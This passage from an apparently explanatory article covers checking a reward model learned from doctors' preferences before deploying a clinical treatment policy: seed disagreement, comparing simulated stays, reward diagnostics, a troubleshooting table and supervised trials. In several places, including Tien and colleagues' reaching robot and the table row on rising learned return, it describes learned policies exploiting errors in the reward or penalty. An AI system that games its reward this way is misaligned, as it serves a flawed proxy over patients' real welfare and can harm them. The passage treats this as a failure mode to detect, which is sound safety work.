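If 40% of seeds learn the wrong aim, a set of five runs will include both right and wrong aims about 91% of the time. If 95% of seeds do, all five runs will be wrong about 77% of the time, and their agreement will be misleading. Agreement between seeds is therefore much weaker evidence of a right aim than disagreement is of a wrong one.

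At step 4, the clinic could simulate the learned policy and a policy that imitates its doctors, starting both from the same patients, then ask the doctors which stay went better. Suppose the reward model predicts that the doctors will prefer the learned policy in 80% of 30 pairs, or 24. Chance would usually shift that count by two or three. If the doctors prefer it in only 12, the reward model is wrong about the behaviour it helped to produce. One such question would have revealed the problem with the feeding robot. As before, the doctors should also be able to mark a simulated stay as impossible.

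Tien and colleagues' diagnostic tools can help with step 5. They measured how much the predicted reward changed when each input changed slightly, and how widely each input ranged under the trained policy. For the reaching robot, they found that the learned reward slightly favored speed and that the robot moved far faster than it did in the training data. The clinic could plot predicted reward against blood pressure to see whether the reward keeps rising once blood pressure exceeds the normal range.

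This inspection is still necessary even with a penalty for leaving the data. Tien and colleagues tried a learned penalty of this kind, and performance got worse because the policy also exploited errors in the penalty.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy is high, but doctors reject the policy's predicted stays | The reward model relies on an incidental feature | Ask about pairs that separate the feature from the real aim |
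| Different seeds lead to different treatments | The answers or the records don't settle the choice | Compare those treatments if the records cover them; otherwise keep usual care |
| The policy hardly differs from one trained on a zero reward | The data or the penalties determine the policy | Check the penalties before paying for more answers |
| The learned return rises but estimated survival falls | The policy exploits an error in the reward | Strengthen the reward penalty and ask about the new behaviour |
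| Doctors call the simulated stays impossible | The transition model is wrong | Find more records or exclude those treatments |
| The off-policy estimate rests on a few stays | The records cover the policy poorly | Keep the policy closer to the doctors' behaviour |

### What only a supervised trial can reveal

A policy can pass all these checks and still harm patients. The transition model, the off-policy estimate and the simulated stays can all contain the same error if the records omit something that guided the doctors' choices. Treatments may also have effects that appear after the 72 hours the records cover, and the hospital's patients or equipment may have changed since the records began.

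The clinic could start with a silent run, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but nobody sees them. This would reveal missing measurements, unfamiliar patients and recommendations doctors find alarming. It can't show whether following the recommendations helps, because every patient still gets the treatment the doctor chose.

Finding that out requires a trial with ethical approval that randomly selects the patients whose doctors see the recommendations. A doctor must approve every treatment, and the clinic must agree in advance when to stop the trial. Such a trial also shows how staff respond, such as whether they accept a bad recommendation because they are busy. If doctors reject the riskiest recommendations, the results apply to the policy under supervision and don't justify using it unsupervised. Rare harms may not appear even in a careful trial. If none of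 300 treated patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 1%.
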